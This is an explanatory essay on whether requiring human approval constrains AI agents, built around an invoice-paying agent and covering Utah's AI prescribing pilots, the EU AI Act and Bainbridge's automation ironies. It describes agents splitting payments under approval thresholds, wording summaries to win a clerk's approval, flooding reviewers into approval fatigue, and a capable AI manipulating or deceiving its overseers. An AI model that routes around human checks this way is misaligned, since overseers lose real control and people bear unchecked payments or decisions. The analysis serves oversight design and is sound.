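# Whether Requiring a Human to Act Can Constrain a Capable AI

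## What it means to require a human, and how the requirement can become nominal

A human-involvement requirement is a rule or mechanism that stops a system from acting unless a person does something. Such requirements are much older than artificial intelligence. A dead-man device stops a train or a machine when the operator lets go of the control, and many companies hold back a large payment until a second employee has signed for it. Developers now build similar requirements into AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as a web browser or a payment account to carry out many-step tasks without a person directing each step. Agents commonly pause to ask their users for permission, and several governance frameworks, including the EU AI Act, call for human oversight of high-risk systems. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace this convergence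 and warn that "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight."

Whether requiring a human to act limits what a capable AI system does, or only adds a person who takes part in name, depends a good deal on what the person must do and what the mechanism can check. The running example is an AI agent that pays a company's invoices. It matches each invoice against a purchase order and sends the money, but any payment above $10,000 waits until a clerk clicks "approve". Similar products are already on sale. *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a suite of agents that process invoices, make payouts and request human input when a decision falls outside preset limits.

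### The forms a requirement can take

The clerk's click is an approval gate, a point at which an AI system must wait for a person to say yes before going on. The company could instead require continuous presence, as a dead-man device does, by letting the agent pay only while a clerk sits at a terminal holding down a key. It could require periodic proof of attention, as vigilance devices on trains do, by freezing payments unless the clerk responds to a prompt every few minutes. It could give the clerk a veto by having the agent announce each large payment an hour ahead and send it unless she objects. Or it could reserve one step for a person, so that money leaves the account only after someone passes a check that software should fail. Payment processors already do something like this. *Beyond the Sum* (2025) describes layers of anti-automation measures at Stripe, an online payments company,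 designed specifically to ensure human involvement in transactions.

A veto differs from the other arrangements because the process runs by default and the person can only divert it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this a switch, and call an approval requirement a gate because the process produces nothing without the person's contribution. If the clerk is ill, the large invoices pile up under a gate but all go out under a veto. Baum and Laux argue that the person's causal role differs in kind between the two, although an older, much-cited scale of automation puts them on neighbouring levels.

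Strictly, a bare veto therefore falls outside the definition this section began with, but it belongs here because people use it when gates become impractical. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that approving each action becomes impossible as agents execute longer chains of actions, and it recommends a mix of approval checkpoints, monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight. A gate is also not always stronger protection than a veto. In Baum and Laux's account, a person who must click for every decision but exercises no judgement is not an overseer, and a well-prepared person with a veto may do better.

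The person's view of what the AI is doing matters as much as her power to stop it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in carrying it out. For example, a clerk who agrees to "pay this month's suppliers" will never see that one account number is wrong. The phrase "human in the loop" covers all these arrangements, which is a reason to be wary of it. *Humanwashing* (2026) complains that describing a human as in, on or next to a loop tells the reader little about who controls what.

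### Judgement and the signal that stands for it

The people who write an approval rule for invoices want the clerk to use judgement, which means looking at each invoice, understanding it and refusing it if something is off. The software can register only that someone clicked. Every form of human requirement has a participation signal, which is what the mechanism actually checks and is different from the judgement it stands for. The signal may be a click, a held key, a timely response to a prompt, or an hour that passes without an objection.

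AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance for developers from Amazon's cloud business, advises logging approvals with timestamps and reviewers' identities. This is sensible, but a name and a time do not show that anyone read the request. The record can even show that the approval came too late to stop anything. In Prince George's County Council's *Performance Audit Office of Procurement Purchasing Card Program* (2025), auditors in Maryland reported that 37% of the card transactions they tested had approval dates later than the purchase.

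Those signatures are an example of nominal participation, in which a person gives the signal but her judgement has no effect on what happens. Participation is substantive when the person understands the action and would stop it if it were bad. This is hard to observe when most actions are good. Suppose the clerk handles 1,000 large payments in a year and five of them are fraudulent. A clerk who approves everything agrees with a perfect clerk 995 times, and in any month without a fraud their logs may be identical. To tell them apart, someone has to see what each does with a bad invoice, and may need to plant one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend doing this, along with tracking whether review time falls while approval rates hold steady. They concede that such tracking is subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop measuring well once people aim at it. A clerk who knows that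 the screen times her can leave it open without reading it, so review time, like a signature, can signal participation without showing that she used her judgement.

Lawmakers have tried to write the judgement itself into the rule. Under the UK's *Data Protection Act 2018*, in wording fully in force since February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The UK's general data protection regulation now contains the same words. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, explains what they require in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* Under this guidance, the person should review the decision while it can still be changed, have the authority and discretion to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. She should do so for every decision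 about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. These rules cover decisions about people, not invoices, but the same test works well for both. A regulator can apply it by interviewing the clerk and sampling her work, but the payment software can only check whether she clicked.

### Four ways the invoice rule loses its force

Here, an optimizer is any process that searches for actions that score well on some measure. Examples include an AI system trained to complete tasks, a clerk trying to empty her queue by five o'clock, and a company trying to shorten its payment times. An optimizer need not intend the result it produces. Suppose the company tries several wordings of the approval request each month, keeps whichever gets the quickest yes, and varies that one the next month. After a year or two it will have a wording that is very good at getting approval, though nobody tried to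 write anything persuasive. An optimizer routes around a requirement when it reaches its goal but the requirement no longer serves its purpose, whether or not its wording is still obeyed.

The invoice rule can fail when something other than the clerk makes the approving click. This can happen through ordinary permissions, without a stolen password. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments combines, in a single identity, controls that finance departments spent decades keeping separate. If the company has given its agent approval rights for some other purpose, the agent may be able to approve the invoice without the clerk. This kind of failure doesn't require AI. The Maryland auditors also found a former agency head who had approved their own purchases.

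Often the clerk clicks to approve an invoice without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues use the common term "approval fatigue" for when users face so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. The Amazon guidance describes this as the predictable result of sending every action to a reviewer, and recommends pausing the agent only where human judgement changes the outcome. A $10,000 threshold is a crude way to follow that advice, and whether it helps depends on how many invoices exceed it. If 240 do in an eight-hour day, the clerk has two minutes for each and no time for anything else. Even a clerk with a short queue can be affected by automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output over other evidence.

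A clerk who reads every request can still fail to protect the company if her approval depends on how the request is worded. Suppose an agent asks her to approve a payment to a supplier whose bank details changed last week. The agent writes the summary, and could accurately describe the payment as "scheduled maintenance, matches purchase order" or as "first payment to a new account", but probably only the second would make her pause. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if developers treat approvals as evidence of success and feed them back into training, the system can come to favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. This can happen without anyone intending to tire the overseer, they write, because the training measures approval when the goal is correct action that someone has scrutinised. Their argument describes a mechanism, and how far real systems behave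 this way is an empirical question.

Finally, the payments may never reach the threshold. A $24,000 bill paid in three instalments of $8,000 goes through without the clerk's approval, so the clerk has no chance to judge it. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023) recounts that by the mid-1980s criminals were breaking large transactions into smaller ones to avoid detection under a US reporting threshold, and that Congress outlawed the practice in 1986. Nextgov's *Old tricks for abusing purchase cards apparently still in use, audit finds* (2011) reports that a US Treasury inspector general identified 843 potential split purchases at the Internal Revenue Service, where the limit was $3,000. The purchases involved 437 cardholders and 3,066 transactions, and some may have been innocent.

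Thresholds do restrain some buyers. Carril (2021), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, found US federal contracts bunching just below the value at which more rules and oversight apply, but he also found that the added scrutiny discouraged some purchases altogether. Bunching doesn't prove splitting, since a buyer can also get under the threshold by trimming an order. Thresholds may restrain an AI agent less. *Searching for Smurfs* notes that splitting takes work because someone must manage all the small transactions, but it would add almost no work for software that already issues payments by the hundred. Splitting does leave much more evidence than an approval clicked without reading. The Palm Beach County Office of Inspector General's *Splitting Purchases* (2025) lists among its red flags two or more similar purchases from one supplier just under an approval limit, and a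 program could add those up.

### Who does the routing around

The person the rule requires, the organisation that wants speed, and the AI system can each cause any of these failures.

| How the rule fails | The clerk | The company | The AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something else supplies the click | Lends a colleague her login | Gives the agent approving rights | Uses an approving right it already holds |
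| The clerk clicks without reading | Skims to clear the queue | Assigns one clerk too many invoices | Sends requests faster than anyone can read them |
| The wording wins approval | Asks for shorter summaries | Keeps the template with the quickest approvals | Produces the phrasing that training rewarded |
| Payments stay under the threshold | Suggests that a supplier bill in parts | Raises the threshold | Schedules instalments that clear sooner |

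Most entries in the clerk's column are things a conscientious person might do in a busy week, when she has a queue and the rule slows her down.

The organisation's part is easier to overlook because it sets the conditions while someone else approves the payments. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of AI in policing, argues that general-purpose systems can deliver the automation they promise only to the extent that human oversight is relaxed, since real oversight takes up the time and expertise the systems were supposed to free. For invoices that seems too strong. Checking a bank account against a contract takes less time than preparing the whole payment, so a company can save labour and still have a clerk who reads. But the company still has an incentive to relax oversight, and it can do so openly. The US Postal Service raised its purchase-card threshold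 from $10,000 to $25,000 in April 2024 to support a programme of facilities investment, according to USPS OIG's *Controls Over Purchase Card Facility Repairs* (2024). The same change at the invoice company would take the $24,000 bill out of the clerk's queue without any splitting. That might be reasonable, and the Singapore Consensus endorses relaxing approval requirements for agents that have demonstrated reliability. But if the company counts approvals as evidence of reliability, a clerk who approves everything without reading it will make the agent look reliable whether or not it is.

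All four failures can happen without anyone planning to deceive, though some official wording implies intent. *Alleged Split Purchases at the VA St. Louis Health Care System* (2018), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG), defines a split purchase as one that a cardholder divides to circumvent a limit. But a supplier who switches from quarterly to monthly bills can get the same sum past the clerk without intending to avoid a limit. Draft guidelines from European data-protection authorities, which Privacy International (2017) quotes with approval, warned that an organisation cannot escape the rules on automated decisions "by fabricating human involvement", which also implies intent. The newer British wording depends only on whether the involvement was meaningful, and the regulator's work with employers suggests why that is the better test.

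Most of the employers in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* believed that their recruitment tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and selected candidates by hand. The ICO saw evidence that the tools were making the decisions in practice. In its case study, software marks candidates green, amber or red, and the manager is trained to review every score. The manager concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated, although a person clicked on each one. Human judgement can therefore inform some decisions in a hiring round but not others.

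An AI agent can learn to bypass a human check without intending to. Suppose its developers train it to get invoices paid on time, and payments under $10,000 clear in minutes while larger ones wait a day for a clerk's approval. Splitting a $24,000 invoice into three payments of $8,000 will then tend to score better than paying it all at once, so training can strengthen the habit of splitting payments whether or not the agent represents the clerk as an obstacle. An agent that deliberately planned around the clerk could send the same three payments.

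## The view that required human approval can hold

A payment above $10,000 waits for the clerk because someone wrote that number into the software. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023) that an AI system could instead work out for itself when to stop and ask. He called this a leash, but admitted that the word is slightly wrong because the model itself enforces the limit.

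Schulman was thinking about a future in which alignment has gone fairly well and the most powerful systems basically do what their developers intend. He argued that AI would still outperform people at nearly every job, and that companies run by AI would make decisions so much faster than companies run by people that there would be strong economic pressure to hand decisions to AI. Militaries and governments might hand over decisions too. Other people had suggested pausing development, or avoiding possibly dangerous kinds of training such as reinforcement learning on long tasks. Schulman thought all these ideas were flawed, and offered the leash as another flawed idea that he hadn't heard many people discuss.

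Under Schulman's proposal, an AI system must get a person's approval before any consequential action, such as a transaction of sufficiently high value or a decision that significantly affects someone, like firing them. The person has to understand the reason for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just press "Okay." The system may have to teach her a good deal of background first, and Schulman suggested that it might even give her a quiz.

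A quiz would be much better evidence than a click that the invoice clerk took part in the decision. If she hasn't looked at the request, she probably can't say which account the money is going to, or why that account changed last week. But if the agent writes both the quiz and the summary she reads beforehand, she can answer every question correctly even if the summary is misleading. The company could reduce this problem by drawing the questions from the contract and the bank's records, which the agent did not write.

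Unlike a fixed threshold, a model that enforces the rule and has learned what it is for can recognise three payments of $8,000 as one bill for $24,000, and ask about the whole bill. But this protection is only as good as the model's training. An agent that has learned to split payments would also decide whether to tell the clerk about them, so a cautious company would keep the fixed threshold as well.

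Schulman thought developers could start immediately, and that the task was challenging but doable with the alignment methods of 2023. An assistant that checks with its user before spending money or giving her password to another site also protects her against phishing, so the feature is useful long before AI runs any companies.

He also said that the leash slows work down, so there will be a lot of pressure to get rid of it. He considered over-regulation the more serious flaw. He said New York's subway trains still have conductors because the conductors' union lobbied for them, and he could imagine every occupation lobbying the government to bar AI from doing its job. Many of the benefits of AI would then disappear. Over-regulation would also make the approvals worse, because as lobbying expands the list of "consequential" actions, the approver's queue will fill with requests that don't need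 her.

### Asking about fewer things

Suppose the agent sends the clerk 200 requests a day, and she needs three minutes to check each one properly. Checking them all would take ten hours, which is longer than her eight-hour day. If only 5% of the requests reach her, she has ten to check, which takes thirty minutes. She could spend ten minutes on each and still have most of the day for other work.

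The other 190 payments go out with nobody looking at them, so a lot depends on how well the company picks the ten. The share of bad payments that the gate stops is the share that the sorting sends to the clerk multiplied by the share of those that she catches. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the sorting finds 90% of the bad payments and the clerk, with time to read, catches 80% of those. The gate then stops 72%. If she skims all 200 instead, she sees every bad payment but might catch only 40%. With these numbers, sorting does better as long as it finds more than half of the bad payments. It does terribly if it picks at random, because ten random payments out of 200 will contain, on average, only 5% of the bad ones.

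There is a little evidence on how people experience checking every AI output. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often checked the answers one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about working out where the system tended to go wrong, or concentrating on borderline cases. These findings describe participants' opinions of their own work, which may not match how many marking errors they caught.

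The companion report to the Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), recommends deciding which actions to escalate by how risky and sensitive they are and whether they can be reversed. It cites a framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority with four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and boundaries that the user has set. A rule built on these triggers would be quite different from the invoice company's plain dollar threshold. A $2,000 payment to a bank account that changed last week deserves the clerk's attention more than a $40,000 payment to a supplier the company has paid every month for ten years. Three similar payments to one supplier in a week might also count as outlier behaviour, which would prevent some of the payment splitting that a dollar threshold encourages.

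Several companies already sort actions in this way. Bengio and colleagues describe three tiers in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's tools for building agents offer a simple confirmation for straightforward actions and a "return of control" when the person must change the details or supply missing context. The second is harder to treat as a formality, because the work can't continue until the person has contributed something. None of these arrangements includes anything like Schulman's quiz.

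Microsoft has likewise argued to US standards officials that humans should review only higher-impact or uncertain actions. Part of the reason is approval fatigue, which Anthropic and Perplexity call a core vulnerability. Anthropic's data on deployed agents are somewhat more encouraging. Experienced users approve more actions automatically, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Bengio and colleagues take this as a sign that oversight changes form with experience rather than simply fading.

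Sorting requests is a good answer to Schulman's first worry, since a company is less likely to abolish a rule that takes thirty minutes a day than one that takes ten hours. But the same reasoning favors cutting the thirty minutes further. Escalating 1% of requests would take six minutes, and the arithmetic doesn't set a lower limit.

### Loosening approval in stages

Utah has tried to set in advance how much evidence an AI system needs for each increase in its freedom. The state lets companies test AI products under agreements that temporarily relax particular rules, and in October 2026 Nolla Health announced a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two physicians independently review and approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient receives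 it. In the next stage, for up to 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. In the last stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves an escalation or a side effect. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

The software must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops" before it can move on from the first stage, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that requires the software to block the prescription or pass the patient to a physician. The company also lists zero serious adverse events and the state's written approval among the conditions for advancing. A severe adverse event pauses the software's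 independent prescribing, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. The office says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating fewer cases to a human.

This arrangement uses approval as a probation period. By the last stage, no prescription has to wait for a physician's approval, so the arrangement no longer requires human involvement in the strict sense. The remaining review is better at finding repeated faults than at stopping single ones. If a fault affects 20 prescriptions in a month, a random 10% sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If it affects a single prescription, the chance is 10%, and by then the patient already has the cream. Every prescription still goes out under a licensed physician's name, including the many that no physician has individually looked at. The name makes clear who is responsible, but the patient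 can't tell from it whether anyone exercised judgement in her case.

The evidence for giving the software more freedom is also fairly limited. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Two physicians approve everything in that stage, so a clean record is partly due to them. The agreement rate is a better measure of the software itself. This evidence may be enough for low-risk creams, and Nolla says it started with acne because the condition is well understood and the risk is low.

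Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, shows how much these details can matter. The pilot covers 192 drugs. Physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, counts these reviews among the pilot's meaningful safeguards, according to Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In April 2026, however, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot.

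The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that officials already considered the pilot safe because it was still in its first phase, in which a licensed physician reviews every renewal. This approval requirement allowed them to continue over the doctors' objections, so much depends on when it is lifted. Under the original agreement, the pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one for each drug on the list. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now requires 250 for each group of medications.

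### What European law demands beyond presence

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output (as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), and disregard or override that output.

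The Act goes further for biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list. Two people must verify the match before anyone acts on it, according to *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. If each would miss a false match one time in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it one time in 25. If both tend to trust the software on the same hard cases, the second person adds much less. The same applies to Nolla's two physicians.

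None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but according to the National Law Review, an amendment published that July delayed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. By then the European standards bodies had published one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, so developers do not yet have an official specification of effective oversight.

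The effect of Article 14 depends partly on which qualities a law can give an overseer. Faas and colleagues draw on earlier research to list four things she needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own conduct (so she can't be exhausted or drunk) and the motivation to do the job properly. Article 14 directly addresses power and knowledge, but it can do less about boredom and fatigue. It also requires the developer only to enable people to stay aware of automation bias, and someone who is aware of it can still over-rely on the system. Critics of such laws doubt that people can provide this oversight at all.

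The EU's Court of Justice has looked instead at what people do with a system's output. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects when they are "based solely on automated processing". The word "solely" had long been a concern, according to *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters. Read literally, it would let a company avoid the restriction by having an employee sign off each result.

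The court's first ruling on the scope of the article, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a private German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions about anyone, because lenders decided independently whether to grant a loan. The court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself automated decision-making if a lender "draws strongly" on it, according to the National Law Review. The judges relied on the German court's description of lenders' behavior, which was that they refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The ruling allows scoring only under certain conditions. The judges sent the case back to the German court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption covered the scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons.

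This gives regulators something to measure. If they can see that a low score nearly always ends in a refusal, they don't have to establish what the loan officer was thinking. But high agreement has been used to support different conclusions. Officials in Utah's pilot treat 95% agreement between the software and the physicians as a reason to let the software act alone, whereas in the SCHUFA case, near-total agreement between low scores and lenders' refusals was a reason to hold that the software had been deciding all along.

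Both could be right, because a physician's agreement counts in the software's favour only if she would have written the same prescription on her own. Nolla's physicians review prescriptions the software has already written, so their agreement rate has the same weakness as the clerk's approvals. Utah could learn more by having the physicians write their own prescriptions for some patients before seeing the software's.

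### Whether a persuadable person can be a safeguard

A person with time, knowledge and authority may still be open to manipulation. Some people who think about AI alignment see this as a reason not to give humans control at all. They argue that a committee reviewing an AI system's proposals is a physical system like any other, so a sufficiently capable AI could predict its decision. If the prediction is accurate, the AI can use it as feedback and the committee doesn't need to meet. On this view, human control in the physical world makes things worse, because a real committee offers more openings for manipulation than a check built into the AI's own decision-making. They think developers should instead try to teach AI a notion of human values that holds up even though people are inconsistent and disagree.

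Researchers who favour human-AI complementarity (combining the strengths of people and AI systems) reply that checking whether the AI has learned those values, and whether its predictions are accurate, takes some form of human input. If the results are good, people can do less, but they can't stop entirely, because values change and systems drift. These researchers add that a system able to predict people perfectly could learn to deceive them, and might behave differently after deployment than in training. They accept that human control has risks, but think that giving all control to the AI does too.

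Predicting the committee's verdict doesn't clearly remove the manipulation either. If a slick presentation would sway the real committee, an accurate prediction will reflect that. An AI system that searches for proposals with a favourable predicted verdict can then find the slick ones even if the committee never meets. Teaching the AI more robust values might avoid this, but someone would then have to check those values, which raises the researchers' question again.

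In their reply, they mainly defended a human role in training, evaluating and monitoring AI systems, and said less about approving decisions as they happen. The reply therefore supports Utah's comparison of software with physicians more directly than it supports the clerk's approval of each large payment. Someone who evaluates a system over several months can compare many cases, consult colleagues and look for patterns, while the clerk sees one request at a time, described in words the agent chose.

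Schulman assumed AI systems that basically do what their developers intend, so his leash was not meant for one set on manipulating its approver. Bengio and colleagues similarly limit their recommended controls to agents that malfunction or that someone has compromised or misused. They leave aside agents that pursue misaligned goals while working exactly as engineered.

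## The view that required humans become nominal participants

An approval requirement can weaken even when the agent is honest and works well. The agent prepares the payments, so the clerk stops preparing them and gradually loses the practice that taught her to recognize a bad invoice. She also has little reason to look closely, because the agent is nearly always right. The company sees how reliable the agent is and gives it more work, until the clerk has more requests than she could check even if she wanted to. Her name is still on every approval, so she gets the blame when a bad payment goes through.

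People who hold this view think most required humans will end up like this clerk unless someone works hard to prevent it. Some steps in their argument have much better evidence than others.

### Losing practice

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) made the classic case for this view. It discussed industrial plants and aircraft in which computers handled routine control while people monitored them and took over in emergencies. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate whatever he can and leave them the rest. Automation therefore removes the easy parts of the job, which kept operators in practice, and makes the hard parts harder.

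An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. But this skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner when she takes over. She will also be taking over because something has gone wrong, when the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge thought that knowledge fades too, because people best remember what they use often, and learn what works by trying it. Many operators of her day had once run their plants by hand, and she reported a concern that automated plants were relying on skills the next generation would never acquire. The invoice company might not notice this problem for years, because a clerk who paid suppliers for a decade before the agent arrived may still spot a strange account number. Her successor, who will only ever have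 approved payments, may not.

Bainbridge also called monitoring "an impossible task" in some cases. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions. The checker can't follow them in real time, so she can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the same human judgement the company didn't trust to make the decisions. The argument seems too strong for invoices, since a clerk can compare an account number with a contract however fast the agent works. It applies better to predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, because no document can settle the question when the decision is made.

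Bainbridge proposed that operators could run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. For the invoice company, this would mean paying its clerk to practise the work the agent now does. If a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them at a speed and by methods the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice at work.

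Bainbridge offered mostly argument, but researchers have since tried to measure whether AI causes this kind of loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the most discussed field study. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced software that flags possible growths. The share of procedures in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections, including that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection and that the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly.

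Randomised experiments avoid the problem of comparing different periods, but their results are mixed. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that the researchers then removed without warning. Those who had used the assistant did worse on the next three problems and persisted less. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. It also reports another experiment, in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Those gains were concentrated among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts, though participants chose how to use it.

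Automation can remove practice, but how people use it seems to matter a lot. An approver is in a fairly bad position because she receives finished work and doesn't need to ask for an explanation. These experiments tested whether people could do a task themselves, but the related skill of catching someone else's mistakes may fade at a different rate.

### Attention when little goes wrong

Citing studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Managers traditionally made operators keep a log to keep them attentive. This participation signal had the same weakness as the clerk's click because, as Bainbridge pointed out, "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

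The half-hour limit doesn't carry over directly to an approval gate, because the clerk receives requests one at a time and must decide on each one, rather than watch a dial. But nearly all the requests are legitimate. If five payments in 1,000 are fraudulent and she spends three minutes on each payment, she works ten hours for every fraudulent one she sees. If better screening cuts the rate to one in 10,000, she works 500 hours for each.

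Most managers would tell the clerk to skim well before then, and they might be right. Suppose she catches 80% of the frauds when there are five in 1,000, so one gets through. If the rate falls to one in 1,000 and she relaxes and catches only 40%, an average of 0.6 get through, so the company is safer even though she contributes less. But this assumes that the remaining frauds are no larger than the old ones, and that nobody has worked out what she no longer reads.

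Software developers already limit their attention in this way. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use AI agents to write code. The developers rarely watched an agent work. They reviewed the code afterwards, often using shortcuts such as relying on the agent's plan, accepting code that passed its tests or skimming a summary of the changes. They also found the agent's code hard to check because they hadn't written it.

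One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier. After reviewing every line, the developer said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." So reading everything doesn't guarantee substantive participation. Another developer read, understood and approved every line, because colleagues would need to know exactly how the code worked. Several interviewees were stricter with established software than with prototypes, which suggests that they were choosing where to focus rather than becoming less attentive overall. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the researchers' own company, and interviews can't show how many errors anyone missed.

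### More requests than anyone can review

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster and at greater scale than their overseers can follow. Reviewers start to trust the output, approve it by reflex and eventually lose the knowledge they would need to object. This can go on for a long time before a failure reveals it.

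More approval requests can reduce protection when they overload reviewers, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) also argues, and an attacker could cause this overload on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

Sending the clerk only 5% of requests helps only for a limited time. At three minutes each, she can check at most 160 requests in an eight-hour day. If she now gets ten a day and the number of payments doubles every year, she will reach her limit in four years. The company must then send her a smaller share, hire another clerk or let her stop reading the requests.

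The invoice company could also let the payments wait. When requests can't proceed without approval, volume alone doesn't make that approval nominal, because unread requests can stay in the queue. Approval becomes nominal only if someone also prefers a quick yes to a long delay. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal when volume persistently exceeds capacity, in settings where capacity grows slowly, outsiders can easily submit more material, and the reviewers or their organisation are held responsible for missed errors. The invoice company is partly protected because it receives only as many genuine invoices as it has purchases, but a team whose agents write code has no such limit.

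Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the load exceeds it, they recommend slowing the system, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers. They also suggest reserving some decisions for people so that they stay in practice. Both measures could work, but they give up some of the speed that companies buy agents for.

### Taking the blame

A clerk whose approval changes nothing can still be useful to her employer as someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this role after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology instead, because the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had limited control.

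One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed on its way from Brazil to France in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost the automatic protection that normally prevents a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, which makes a stall worse. The other tried to correct this, but neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

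French investigators listed several causes, including the crew's training and the feedback the aircraft gave them, but American news outlets focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. The junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft. Elish notes that other writers have blamed the loss of flying skills, much as Bainbridge would have predicted.

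Elish credits automation with making flying much safer overall, and she doesn't argue that airlines should give it up or that the pilots made no mistakes. Her evidence concerns public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and she leaves legal liability aside. She also gives a counterexample, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had traced the fault. Blaming the operator is therefore a tendency that a good investigation can overcome. At the invoice company, though, an investigator who starts from a log of names and approval times will find the clerk first.

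### How oversight can excuse a bad system

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can itself do harm. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and material on two controversial American tools for predicting risk. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasised human discretion and seven required human input to be "meaningful".

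Green finds problems with all of these approaches. A rule against solely automated decisions encourages agencies to add a token human. He concludes from experiments and court records that people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases, so giving them discretion doesn't help much. The policies that require meaningful input don't define it precisely, and he argues that what they do require is either unlikely to improve decisions or very hard to achieve.

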